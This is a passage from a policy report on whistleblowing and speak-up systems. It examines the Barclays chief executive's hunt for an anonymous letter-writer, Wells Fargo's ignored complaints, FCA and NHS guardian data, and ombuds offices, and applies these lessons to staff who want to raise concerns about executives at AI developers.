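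| 11 July | He tells the security team that he has clearance, and it resumes the search |
| 27 July | Contacts in the US supply the date, time, place and cost of the letter's postage |
| 28 July | He attends a board meeting that notes how the whistleblowing policy applies to anonymous letters |
| 3 August | The security team says it can't obtain video of the purchase or identify the author |

Staley took the conversation of 8 July to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report, and that he could therefore decide what to do about it. The FCA accepted that he had misunderstood, but said he should have asked for explicit confirmation and told compliance what he planned. Barclays' policy did allow compliance to identify an anonymous author if investigators found that the allegations were false and malicious. That exception is a reasonable defense against abuse, but Staley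 had decided for himself that the allegations were false and malicious, although the letter partly concerned him and the investigation had not formally ended.

*NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarizes the order from the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Barclays' New York branch. The order's account is harder to reconcile with a simple misunderstanding. It says that in July the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley that both letters were whistleblowing matters, urged him not to try to find out who wrote them, and said that the narrow exceptions did not apply. The team head came away thinking that Staley had agreed. Nobody in compliance wrote these warnings down, which must have made it harder to test Staley's later account of what he had understood.

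Hamblin also describes how the bank traced the postage. An analyst at Barclays got help from a US postal inspector after someone at the bank described the letter as "a threat to the bank" that involved "potential criminal activity". Nobody told the inspector that the letter was about hiring an executive. A chief executive trying to find out who wrote a letter can therefore draw on police powers as well as the company's own.

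### How the board found out

Barclays (2017) said that its board first heard of the search early that year, because an employee had raised concerns, including one about the adequacy of the whistleblowing procedures. The search had ended about five months earlier. The board hired a law firm, Simmons & Simmons, under the deputy chairman's direction, and told the regulators. The board accepted that Staley had honestly believed he was allowed to look for the author. It reprimanded him in writing and promised to cut his pay, but declared "unanimous confidence" in him.

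The FCA judged that Staley had been negligent but found no breach of the separate rule that requires integrity. It set its fine at 10% of his annual income of about £4.6 million, then took off 30% because he settled early, which left £321,200. The PRA imposed a fine of almost the same size, bringing the total to £642,430, which would have been £917,800 without the discount. Barclays also cut his pay for 2016 by £500,000 (Kelly, Gadhia and colleagues, 2018, *UK Regulators Fine Barclays’ CEO for Errors of Judgement*), so he lost about a quarter of a year's income in total.

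The UK regulators took no enforcement action against the bank itself, but New York fined it $15 million in December 2018, as Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) reports. Staley remained chief executive until 2021, when he left over his account of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The tribunal ruling against him in 2025 also concerned that relationship, not the letters.

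### The annual list for the regulators

Barclays also agreed to new reporting duties. The PRA's *Written Notice* (2018) required it to send the regulator three kinds of information for each year from 2018 to 2020:

- every whistleblowing case against a senior manager or director, including who the accused was, how the bank investigated and who oversaw the investigation;
- every attempt to identify an anonymous reporter, with evidence of how the bank had followed its policy;
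- every claim that the bank had retaliated against someone for reporting.

The whistleblowers' champion normally had to sign a certificate that the information was accurate and complete.

The board of an AI developer could demand the same list without waiting for a regulator. The board would learn about every accusation against an executive, including those investigators dismissed, and could ask why the accused's subordinate had overseen a case. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are a step in this direction, but its policy doesn't require this much detail.

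The people who compile such a list have to know what happened. In July 2016 Staley did not tell compliance that he had resumed his search, so compliance could not have reported it. For the search to be reported, the security team would have had to keep its own record and send it to somebody other than the chief executive. Barclays changed how it oversees that team after the case.

### Did the safeguards work?

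There is a good case that banking rules changed how the bank handled the report against its chief executive. Compliance treated the shareholder letter as a whistleblowing report without asking him, and the investigators reached their own conclusion about it. Senior colleagues told him to stop searching for the letter's author, and he did for 12 days. When the board learned of the search, it brought in outside lawyers and notified the regulators, who then punished the chief executive. Nothing similar has happened in any of the publicly known disputes at AI developers.

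The allegations about the hiring process also turned out to be unsubstantiated. The regulators still fined Staley for how he had handled them, so a whistleblower did not have to be right to be protected. An engineer who reports a failed test needs this kind of protection, because they may have misread the result.

But the penalties came about two years after the search, and the author stayed anonymous partly through luck. The security team learned where and when somebody had bought the postage, and might have identified the buyer if it had obtained video of the purchase. The safeguards against this had all failed. Staley saw the letter within two days, then received updates on a case in which he was a witness and partly the accused. The security team took his word that he had clearance for the search.

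KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* lists further failures described in the New York order. Barclays had no procedure for reports that implicated senior management, and it exempted its most senior managers and directors from whistleblowing training. According to the New York regulator, the board was right to discuss the letter with Staley but then failed to keep him out of the investigation. Staley's chief of staff had attended the 29 June meeting but raised no objection when the search resumed.

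The FCA's account records little action by the champion. Its chronology mentions the champion only in the title of the monthly report, a copy of which went to the accused.

The Barclays case tested the new rules only in part, because only the champion role was in force in the summer of 2016. The remaining rules took effect on 7 September, about a month after the search ended. Those rules would probably have made it clearer that a letter from a shareholder counts as a report, since they protect anyone who reports. But the FCA's summary of them contains no express ban on showing a report to the person it accuses. Orrick notes that Barclays added procedures to prevent this after the scandal.

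The case is therefore much better evidence that regulators can punish a chief executive than that the rules restrain one. Its effect on staff is also hard to guess, because they saw the chief executive punished for trying to find out who wrote a report, but also saw him keep his job with the board's full support.

The security team's role is probably the most useful detail for an AI developer. Security staff work for the chief executive and can usually see who opened a document or copied a file. That is far more than Barclays could learn from an envelope. OpenAI's policy lists security teams among those that may investigate misconduct. A company could forbid its security team to try to identify the person who made a report without written approval from a named independent director. If Barclays' security team had followed such a rule, it would have refused Staley's request on 11 July.

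### What the FCA's figures show

The FCA publishes figures on the reports it receives directly, but these cannot show how many people used their employer's channel or stayed silent. Its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* (2026) lists 355 reports between January and March, containing 906 allegations. *FCA receives 210 whistleblower complaints over Consumer Duty in Q1* (Nelson, 2026) reports that 173 of the allegations were about the behavior, conduct and integrity of senior managers and leadership. This was the second most common subject, after breaches of the duty to treat retail customers well.

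The next quarter was similar. *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (Chmiel, 2026) gives 333 reports and 886 allegations, 153 of them about leadership. So people do accuse senior managers when they can go to someone outside the firm. In 69% of the reports, they also told the FCA who they were, perhaps because their employer has no power over the FCA.

| Outcome of closed reports | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
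|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a person's approval | 23 (9%) | 56 (14%) |
| Lesser action, such as writing to or visiting the firm | 80 (30%) | 114 (29%) |
| Informed the FCA's work, with no direct action | 135 (51%) | 193 (49%) |
| Not a sign of harm, or another outcome | 27 (10%) | 32 (8%) |
| Total | 265 | 395 |

The FCA acted on roughly two reports in five, which suggests a reasonable chance of a response. However, it doesn't link what each report was about to its outcome, so we can't tell how often it acted on reports about leaders. The law also restricts what the FCA can tell people about what it did with their reports, so someone whose report led to action may still conclude that nothing happened.

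The long-run trend in reports to the FCA is hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues note that annual reports fell from 1,340 in 2014/15 to 900 in the year to March 2017, so most or all of the fall probably had little to do with rules that took full effect only in September 2016. The FCA received 688 reports in the first half of 2026, which would return the annual number to about its old peak if that pace continued. Staff may be going to the regulator more often because they trust it more or because they trust their employers less.

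### Misconduct inside firms

In February 2024 the FCA asked insurers, insurance intermediaries, brokers and wholesale banks (which serve companies and other institutions) about non-financial misconduct, such as bullying, discrimination and sexual harassment. The 984 firms that answered, which had about 326,000 employees, recorded 1,363 incidents in 2021 and 2,347 in 2023, an increase of 72%, according to Birketts' *FCA publishes the findings from its non-financial misconduct survey*. The pandemic may explain part of the rise, and the FCA warned that a high number may be a sign that staff feel able to speak up.

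Most incidents came to light outside whistleblowing channels, most commonly through formal grievances. Mondaq's *The FCA's non-financial misconduct survey* puts the share that firms detected through whistleblowing at 32% in wholesale banks and 6% in wholesale intermediaries. Its overall figure of 16% is probably an unweighted average of the sectors. Wholesale banks employ more than two thirds of the staff and recorded the most incidents per employee, so the share across all incidents would be higher.

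The whistleblowing rules may have contributed to the high share at banks. But many of these banks are much larger than the intermediaries, and a large firm has more reason to run a hotline and more staff who don't know whom else to ask. Insurers had similar rules too, so a simple comparison of sectors can't separate the effect of the rules from that of other differences.

Wholesale banks did not uphold 45% of recorded incidents, compared with 21% at insurance intermediaries. Staff at wholesale banks may have made weaker complaints, or the banks may have been quicker to reject them. Across all sectors, firms rarely cut anyone's pay after misconduct. The headline results are grouped by type of misconduct and by sector, so an employee can't learn from them what would happen if she accused an executive.

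The FCA has since extended its conduct rules to cover bullying, harassment and violence against colleagues at about 37,000 firms outside banking. From 1 September 2026, according to Chmiel, such behaviour can break the rules at those firms if it is connected to the person's role. Firms may also have to mention serious, proven cases in references for future employers. The prospect of a damaging reference could deter a manager from bullying someone who reported him. It seems less likely to deter quiet exclusion, which is harder to prove. The extension is only three months old, so there is little evidence about its effects.

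### What bank employees say

The Financial Services Culture Board, an industry body, surveyed staff at its member firms every year from 2016 to 2022. About 42,000 employees at 23 firms answered in 2022. The board reports that when the surveys began, only 62% of employees felt that senior leaders meant what they said, and 58% that leaders took responsibility when things went wrong. FIN, a financial news site, reports that scores on leadership, speaking up and openness to challenge improved steadily over the seven years.

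This is encouraging, but the surveys began in the year the rules came in, so there is no earlier trend for comparison. The firms were also members of a body that existed to improve culture, and they may have improved without the rules. The Financial Services Culture Board's *FSCB annual survey datasets user guide* explains that the surveys were not intended to measure culture directly. Wainwright, the board's head of data science, wrote that it is very difficult to demonstrate a link between a firm's scores and its later conduct.

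Figures from Ireland give a rough idea of how many bank employees stay silent. KPMG's *Bridging the gap* (2021) reports that about 20% of staff in Irish banks had at least once kept a concern to themselves because they feared the consequences or expected no action. Some of the other staff never had a concern, so the share who stayed silent among those who did must be higher than 20%. Almost 60% of staff thought their bank had made progress towards a culture of speaking up.

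### Does the champion make a difference?

None of these surveys isolates the effect of the whistleblowers' champion. The champion role and the Senior Managers Regime started on the same day, and most of the other whistleblowing rules followed six months later, so any of them could have caused a change in staff attitudes.

The closest thing to an evaluation is the FCA's 2018 review of banks' whistleblowing arrangements, *Retail and Wholesale Banking*. The FCA found that every bank had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and that the champions were providing independent oversight. One champion had contacted people who had reported concerns to ask whether they had suffered for it. Some had commissioned reviews of their bank's arrangements.

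The same review found that most banks needed to improve how they documented investigations, and that some could not show how they would protect reporters from retaliation. Some had wrongly told staff that they must report internally before going to the FCA. The champions were responsible for these things, so having a champion was not enough to get them right, at least in the first two years. The FCA was reviewing its own rules, and it did not compare these banks with similar ones that had no champion.

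A researcher could compare deposit-takers just above the £250 million threshold with those just below it, which aren't required to have a champion. But the comparison would be difficult because institutions this small receive very few reports. One credit union told the FCA that it would not be unusual for a credit union to receive none in a year.

### Wells Fargo

A single letter reached the Barclays board directly, but the board of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, learned very little from a great many staff reports. Wells Fargo had set its branch staff such demanding sales targets that many opened accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to the authorities, and the public learned that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees for this over roughly five years.

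Some staff had called the bank's internal ethics line. In April 2017 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own failures. According to the review, the agency's examiners knew in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the incentive plans. The examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, why there were so many, and she replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. Edmondson's hospital study makes her explanation plausible, but the supervisor found no record that its examiners had checked it.

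Wells Fargo's independent directors published their own investigation in the same month. They found that departments such as human resources and legal had treated each case as one person's wrongdoing, and that nobody had looked at the cases together. In May 2015 the board's risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people. The directors said they learned the much larger number only from the 2016 settlement. They had an interest in blaming executives for what the board didn't know, although an outside law firm helped with the investigation.

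The directors' investigation did not identify a pattern of retaliation against branch staff who complained about sales practices, but the US Department of Labor found retaliation in individual cases. In 2017 it ordered Wells Fargo to pay about $5.4 million to a former manager in Los Angeles who had reported suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics line. It also ordered the bank to pay about $577,500 to a former branch manager who had reported that staff were opening accounts without customers' permission. The bank contested both orders. Both findings can be true, because investigators looking for a pattern among thousands of employees can miss a few serious cases.

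An AI developer could repeat Wells Fargo's mistake with far fewer reports. If six engineers each complain that a launch was rushed, OpenAI's procedure lets compliance close every complaint as a disagreement about a business decision. Someone independent of the executive who ordered the launches would have to read all six complaints together to notice that they are about the same person's decisions.

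## What can ombuds offices and speak-up guardians do?

The channels at AI developers and banks all start with a report, but an engineer who isn't sure what she has seen may want to talk to someone first, without triggering any action. Many universities, companies and public bodies have an ombuds office for this purpose. An ombuds listens in confidence, explains the options and can raise a problem without revealing who mentioned it. England's health service has gone further and built a national network of speak-up guardians, who take concerns to managers and press for a response.

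### How an ombuds office works

The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) prints the profession's existing standards next to a proposed new wording. Both versions have the same four principles:

- Independence: the ombuds works outside the normal chain of command and decides alone whether to take up a concern.
- Impartiality: the ombuds has no stake in the outcome and does not argue for anyone, including the visitor.
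- Informality: the ombuds does not investigate, discipline people or make business decisions, and nobody has to visit the office before using a formal procedure.
- Confidentiality: the ombuds does not reveal who came or what they said, apart from a few exceptions.

These principles depend on one another. For example, an ombuds who ran investigations would have to show the evidence to the accused person, who could often work out where it came from.

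For the engineer from the opening example, a visit might go like this:

1. She calls from her own phone. The ombuds explains the exceptions to confidentiality before she says anything important.
2. She describes the failed test and the release order. The ombuds asks which parts she saw herself and which she is guessing, such as whether the board knows.
3. They go through her options. She could ask the chief executive's team for its reasoning, report to compliance, write to a director, contact a regulator or do nothing. The ombuds explains where each option leads but doesn't choose for her.
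4. She decides what the ombuds may do. With her permission, the ombuds might ask a director whether the board sees every failed test, without mentioning her or this release.
5. The ombuds destroys any notes that could identify her.

This would help an engineer who can't tell concealment from bad judgment, because she could find out more before accusing anyone. The standards also give an ombuds access to relevant people and information, so the ombuds could ask what directors received about each of the last ten releases, with the failed test as one item among many.

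The ombuds may also notice a pattern across several visits and can tell the company about it without naming the visitors. At Wells Fargo, nobody noticed a pattern across the complaints.

An ombuds may break confidentiality if there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm. It is unclear whether releasing a model after a failed test would qualify. The harm might be very large but uncertain and months away, and the ombuds would have to judge this without being able to order a technical review. An AI developer would do well to settle the question in the office's charter, so that visitors know in advance.

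### Why telling an ombuds is not telling the company

A company has legal notice of a problem when it officially knows about it. Notice can oblige the company to act and make it liable if it doesn't. Under the association's standards, an ombuds has no authority to receive notice of claims or complaints unless a law expressly says otherwise. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), which contains a model law for ombuds offices, has the same rule. The American Bar Association (2004) had revised its earlier standards partly to clarify this point.

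The rule that a conversation with the ombuds does not put the company on notice lets the visitor stay in control. If it did, the company might have to open an investigation the visitor did not want, and the ombuds could no longer promise confidentiality.

Talking only to the ombuds can also leave the engineer without legal protection. Suppose her manager pushes her out two months later. To win a retaliation claim, she would normally have to show that the company knew she had raised a concern, and her visit to the ombuds doesn't show that. Any legal deadline for making a claim would also keep running while she considered her options. She therefore needs to make a formal report at some point if she wants legal protection, and a good ombuds will tell her so early.

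A company could exploit the same rule by steering inconvenient complainants to the ombuds so that it never officially learns what they know. The standards make visits voluntary, which helps, but a human resources officer can still recommend the ombuds without mentioning the other options.

### Confidentiality in court

An ombuds can promise to keep a report from the chief executive, but a court may still order its disclosure. The best-known American case is *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997). After losing his job at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, Frank Carman sued the company for age discrimination and asked for records from its ombuds. The trial judge refused to order their release because the ombuds had promised confidentiality. A federal appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the company had not justified a legal privilege for ombuds like the one that protects a client's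 conversations with a lawyer.

The judges also doubted that the lack of a privilege would scare many employees away. They thought an employee deciding whether to confide in an ombuds would worry much more about the ombuds telling management than about a lawsuit years later. That seems right for most visitors, but it is less convincing for someone with a concern about a chief executive, who may well expect the matter to end in court.

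In this case, the former employee wanted the records and the company wanted to keep them secret. Guidance from the International Ombuds Association describes how an organization can cite confidentiality to object to such requests. Strong confidentiality can therefore protect a visitor from exposure but also deprive her of helpful evidence, so she should keep her own notes of what she saw and when.

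The law on ombuds confidentiality may become clearer. On 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association urged every US state to adopt its model law, under which nobody could compel an ombuds to disclose confidential information. Only offices that met all four principles would qualify. Where a state hasn't passed such a law, an office has to rely on earlier court decisions, other statutes and the argument that it has an implied contract with its visitors to protect confidentiality.

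### Do ombuds offices bring out concerns?

Mary Rowe, an ombuds at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about four decades, has written widely on why people hesitate to report. Rowe, Wilcox and Gadlin (2009), all experienced ombuds, described visitors who were afraid of damaging relationships, feared bad consequences they couldn't specify, or thought their evidence was too weak. These reasons resemble those Milliken and colleagues heard in their interviews. But the three drew on their own practice, so they could describe only people who had reached an ombuds or a similar office.

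An ombuds office is most helpful to people with weak evidence, because visitors don't have to prove anything. It is less helpful to people who think reporting is futile, because it has no power to fix the problem.

In 2016, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedures, published a large study of ombuds in federal agencies. The researchers, including Rowe, surveyed ombuds, conducted interviews and wrote case studies. People who ran or worked with the offices said the offices caught problems early and settled disputes before they became formal. The conference recommended that more agencies consider creating such offices. The evidence was mostly self-reported, and the researchers did not compare similar agencies with and without an ombuds, so the study does not show how many concerns would otherwise have stayed hidden.

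Some ombuds offices ask visitors what they would have done if the office had not existed. If many say they would have kept quiet, the office may be bringing out concerns that would otherwise have gone unreported. However, people are poor at judging what they would have done, and visitors who had a good experience are probably more willing to answer. A large company could run a better test by opening an office at some sites before others and surveying all staff at every site about concerns they had kept to themselves.

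### Who controls the office?

The chief executive may approve the ombuds's budget and renew the ombuds's contract. An ombuds in that position can handle nearly every problem in the company very well and still hesitate when a concern is about the chief executive.

The standards address this only in part. An ombuds should be able to manage the office's budget without undue influence, but the standards do not specify who sets its size. The model law does not specify this either, and it has no rule on who may dismiss the ombuds. The American Bar Association had a more precise test in 2004, which was whether anyone the ombuds might receive complaints about could retaliate by abolishing the office, removing the ombuds or cutting the budget. Under that test, an office that depends on the chief executive is not independent enough to handle a concern about the chief executive.

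The wording proposed in the International Ombuds Association's *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics* (2026) may make this slightly worse. Under the current wording, an ombuds program should report to the "highest authority possible within the organization", which at a company would be the board. The new text refers instead to the highest level of "senior leadership" needed to ensure independence, and a chief executive could fairly easily read that as meaning their own position. The association describes the changes as clarifications, and in June 2026 it was seeking a last round of comments from members before its formal review.

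The European Investment Bank (EIB, 2025) based the charter for its ombuds office on the same four principles. The charter has the ombuds advise the bank's president on trends and systemic problems. This makes sense for most trends, since the president can change the policies that cause them, but not for a trend that involves the president.

### England's speak-up guardians

Sir Robert Francis, a barrister who had led an inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, reviewed how the NHS treated staff who spoke up. In 2015 he recommended that every NHS trust, the type of body that runs most English hospitals, have someone staff could take concerns to, and that an independent national officer support the people in this role. His recommendations led to the creation of speak-up guardians and the National Guardian's Office.

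A guardian is more active than an ombuds. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) explains that guardians help secure a timely response and make sure the person who raised the concern hears what happened. They also record cases and report to the board. Each trust chooses its own guardian, who should be able to go directly to the chief executive and a non-executive director. A guardian can therefore bypass a hostile chief executive, but usually works for the organization that the chief executive runs.

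By March 2026 there were 1,519 registered guardians at 820 organizations, up from about 200 guardians in 2017. Of these guardians, 417 worked for NHS trusts and the rest for hospices, family doctors, private providers and other bodies.

The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine years, and the table shows some of them. The last column gives the share of people who said they would speak up again, among those who gave feedback.

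| Year (April to March) | Cases | Anonymous | Perceived retaliation | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 5.1% | not listed |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 9.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 11.6% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases brought to guardians rose more than fivefold in eight years. Part of the increase came from new guardians outside NHS trusts, but cases in trusts alone rose from 15,089 in 2019/20 to 33,609 in 2025/26. People do use a channel that consists of a named person. NHS trusts employ roughly 1.5 million people, so the 2025/26 figure is about two cases for every 100 staff, but nobody knows how many other staff had a concern and didn't raise it.

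In nearly nine out of ten cases, people told the guardian who they were even though they could have stayed anonymous, which is a strong result for confidential reporting. But the anonymous share has risen for three years in a row. This may be because staff have slightly less confidence in guardians, or because more trusts offer an online form.

The retaliation figure is less reassuring than it looks. It is the share of cases in which someone indicated that they had been treated badly for speaking up, not the share of people who suffer for going to a guardian. It may miss a nurse whose manager starts to exclude her six months after the guardian closes her case. The number of cases with reported bad treatment also tripled, from 361 to 1,104, because the total number of cases grew so much.

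The feedback figures have a similar weakness, since they come from 10,387 responses to 37,770 cases. The share saying yes fell from 85.3% to 75.9%, while the share who said they didn't know rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. The share saying no barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.8%. The office introduced a new record system in April 2025, which may explain some of the last year's rise in "don't know" answers, but the share saying yes was already falling before then.

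### Safety concerns became a smaller share

In 2017/18, 32.0% of guardians' cases involved patient safety or quality. By 2025/26 the share had fallen to 17.5%, although the number of such cases had nearly tripled to 6,618. Cases involving poor behavior by colleagues (41.3%) or staff safety or wellbeing (40.7%) are now much more common. A case can fall under more than one heading.

An AI developer should probably expect the same. If it opened an office for concerns about catastrophic risk, many visitors would come about a rude manager or an unfair promotion. These complaints would take up time, but they would also make it harder for anyone who sees a colleague walk in to guess whether that colleague has a grave accusation to make.

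Professional status still affects who raises cases. Doctors and dentists raised 6.9% of them, and nurses and midwives 27.7%. The Royal Wolverhampton trust, which has more than 17,000 staff, recruited 16 volunteers from different professions to help colleagues reach the guardians. Its guardians say that doctors now speak up more often, but they give no figures. An AI developer could easily copy this idea, since a researcher may prefer to talk first to somebody who knows what a failed test means.

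The National Guardian's Office also found that visa problems and fear of losing future work discouraged some groups of staff from speaking up. Many AI researchers in the United States are on work visas too. If the engineer is one of them and is dismissed, she could lose the right to stay in the country as well as her shares, and no guardian or ombuds can protect her from that.

### Did guardians make staff more confident?

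Jones and colleagues (2022) carried out the main independent evaluation of the guardian role, interviewing 87 guardians and studying six trusts in depth. Trusts differed widely in how they had set up, funded and used the role, and some guardians had far too little time for it. This makes it risky to compare trusts by their number of cases, because a low number may mean that staff are happy or that the guardian is available only one day a week. The study examined how trusts had put the role into practice, so it doesn't show whether guardians reduced harm to patients.

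The NHS Staff Survey gives a less encouraging picture than the growth in cases. The National Guardian's Office reports these results for 2025:

| Type of concern | Felt safe raising it | Trusted the organization to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest level in five years. A year earlier, *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025), from the National Guardian's Office, also reported falling confidence that organizations would address concerns, even as guardians received a record number of cases.

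Guardians seem to have done more to reduce the risk of punishment than to raise the chance that a problem gets fixed, probably because they can ask a manager for an answer but can't require one. We also don't know what the survey results would be without guardians, because every trust has to have one. Confidence might have fallen further without them.

### Concerns about executives

The national figures can't show how often staff take concerns about executives to a guardian, because cases are classified by theme and by the profession of the person who came forward, but not by the seniority of the person the concern was about. Recording seniority would have made the figures far more useful here, though it might also have made people identifiable in small trusts.

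The available evidence is indirect. In 2025/26, 37.2% of guardians' support calls to the national office were from those who needed help in the role, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or time. A guardian who can't get protected hours from the executives is in a weak position to challenge one of them.

In October 2026, staff of the group that runs St George's and Queen Mary's hospitals in London publicly told its board that colleagues had faced repercussions for speaking up (McCarthy, 2026, *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions*). Trusts like these must have a speak-up guardian. The staff may have gone to the guardian first, or may have decided that speaking in public would protect them better. It's a single episode, but it suggests that having a guardian does not by itself make people feel safe. A concern can also reach a hospital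 board and still have no effect, as the Countess of Chester case showed.

### The end of the National Guardian's Office

In July 2025, Dr Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient safety recommended abolishing the National Guardian's Office. She argued that trusts now had guardians and could take responsibility for them, while the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers, checked that the arrangements worked. The government agreed, and the office closed on 30 June 2026. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out what replaced it.

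The standard NHS contract still requires guardians for 2026/27. NHS England, the body that runs the health service, now offers them advice and training. The public register of guardians has closed, so each organization has to publish its guardian's contact details. The national office's reviews of how organizations handle speaking up have ended. NHS England still collects figures from trusts and regional planning boards, but has paused collection from family doctors and private providers while it reviews the arrangements.

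There are reasonable arguments for abolishing the office. It had no power to compel a trust to act, and many respondents to NHS England's consultation felt that the office's reviews had not had the intended impact. Staff confidence was also falling while it existed. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, accepts that the old structure could not have solved the underlying problems alone. But it objects that inspections are infrequent and that the new arrangements will work worst where leaders are already hostile to people who speak up. According to a Health Service Journal report summarized by Patient Safety Learning, experts expect a "chilling effect" on staff.

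Two of the less prominent changes matter most for concerns about executives. First, guardians under pressure from their own chief executive could previously call an office outside the health service's management. They must now call NHS England, which has promised to keep this advice separate from its work on whistleblowing reports. Second, organizations, rather than guardians, are now responsible for submitting the case figures. NHS England wanted clearer accountability, but the change also puts an executive who would like a lower number closer to the person who submits it.

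NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support* (2026) tells leaders to "empower guardians to act independently". A good leader will do this, but the guardian's independence then depends on the leader, just as an ombuds's independence depends on the chief executive who renews their contract. National counseling for guardians ends on 31 December 2026, after which each employer has to arrange it. It is much too early to know whether staff will use guardians less, and the pause in collecting some of the figures will make it harder to find out.

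### The two models on the three tests

| Test | Ombuds office | Speak-up guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | People visit, but the share of those with a concern who do so is unknown | 37,770 cases in 2025/26; the share is also unknown |
| Gaming | A false story achieves little because the office can't punish anyone; a company can use the office to avoid legal notice | Organizations submit the figures about themselves |
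| Protection | Strong secrecy, but a visit alone gives little legal protection | The guardian can pursue bad treatment, but has to persuade the employer |

An ombuds is better at keeping a concern confidential, but a guardian is more likely to get an answer. The guardian looks like the better choice for a concern about an ordinary manager, because somebody senior can act on it. If the concern is about a chief executive, the engineer may first need an ombuds while she works out what she knows, and then someone with the guardian's duty to follow the matter up.

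One person would struggle to be both an ombuds and a speak-up guardian. An ombuds who presses for action on an engineer's behalf is no longer impartial, and the chief executive is entitled to visit the same office and expect fair treatment. A small developer that can afford only one should decide which role it is offering and tell staff clearly.

### What an office at an AI developer would need

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reporting policies do not list an ombuds office among their channels. A developer could have one without saying so publicly, though it would have little reason to hide it. AIWI has offered a partial substitute called Third Opinion, a service that lets employees of AI companies put questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential details. These experts can tell an engineer whether a failed test sounds serious, but they have no right to speak to the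 company's directors.

When a concern is about a founder, the terms of the ombuds's appointment matter more than the four principles. The independent directors should choose the ombuds, without a shortlist from the founder. The ombuds should serve a single fixed term of perhaps five years, which would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal. Only the independent directors should be able to end the term early, by a recorded vote and for reasons listed in the contract. The ombuds should hold no shares in the company, since a damaging revelation about the founder could destroy much of their value.

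The same directors should set the budget for the whole term, including money for a technical adviser and a lawyer. Under the commentary to the American Bar Association's model law, the ombuds would get separate counsel when the ombuds and the company's general counsel agree that their interests diverge, but the ombuds must also be free to decide alone whether to seek outside advice. The charter should adopt only the second rule, because the general counsel usually works for the founder.

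The ombuds should meet the independent directors in private every quarter. If they meet only in an emergency, the founder will know something is wrong and start asking who has complained. The ombuds also needs the right to call a meeting within a day or two, because a release may be two weeks away. The ombuds should have no duty to tell the founder what was discussed.

An ombuds at an AI developer should have separate phones, email and storage, and an office away from the main building. The model law is less strict about technology and lets an ombuds use the organization's systems without losing independence. That is reasonable at a university, but an AI developer's security team could search those systems for the names of people who visited the ombuds, and the Barclays case showed that a chief executive may ask for such a search.

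None of these terms helps much if the founder controls enough votes to replace the directors. The ombuds would then need a contract with someone the founder can't remove. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might be able to hold that contract. A developer without such a body could hire an outside firm on a long contract with a large penalty for early cancellation, but a determined founder could pay the penalty.

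Even an ombuds with all these protections could not determine whether the chief executive hid the test. The office could pass the engineer's question to the independent directors without naming her. The directors would still need someone who could demand the original results, and they might have only days to act.

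## How are reporting systems gamed, and what do report counts mean?

Cases brought to England's speak-up guardians have grown, but it's impossible to tell from the count alone whether staff saw more wrongdoing or became more willing to report it. The ambiguity is worse for reports about leaders, where the count is often zero. If a board has never received a complaint about its chief executive, the chief executive may be honest, or staff may be too afraid to complain.

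### Why a count can rank companies wrongly

The number of reports a company receives is roughly

N = M × u

where M is the number of people with a concern and u is uptake, the share of them who report it. Here are three invented companies with 1,000 employees each:

| Company | People with a concern | Uptake | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| B | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| C | 80 | 25% | 20 |

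A and B have the same amount of misconduct, but based on report counts, A looks three times as bad. C has twice as much misconduct as A but receives fewer reports.

Zero reports can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose five people know that the chief executive hid a failed test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A board that initially put the chance of such a problem at 20% should lower its estimate only to about 16% after receiving no reports. If each person had a 50% chance of reporting, silence would lower the estimate to below 1%. This calculation assumes that the five decide independently. In practice they probably influence one another, which makes silence even less reassuring.

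Small companies often receive no reports. The University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons' *Whistleblowing Report 2018* found that only 4% of small and medium-sized Swiss companies with a reporting channel had received a report in the past year.

### Do more reports mean a worse company?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University. They summarized an early version of their study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The study used records from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies, without names or the text of the reports. The sample later grew to nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American companies, according to Pelletier's *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019).

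Stubben and Welch used three measures of how active each company's reporting system was, including the number of reports, and compared this activity with the company's later lawsuits and settlements. The table shows the differences associated with an increase in activity of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation between companies.

| Outcome | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
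| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

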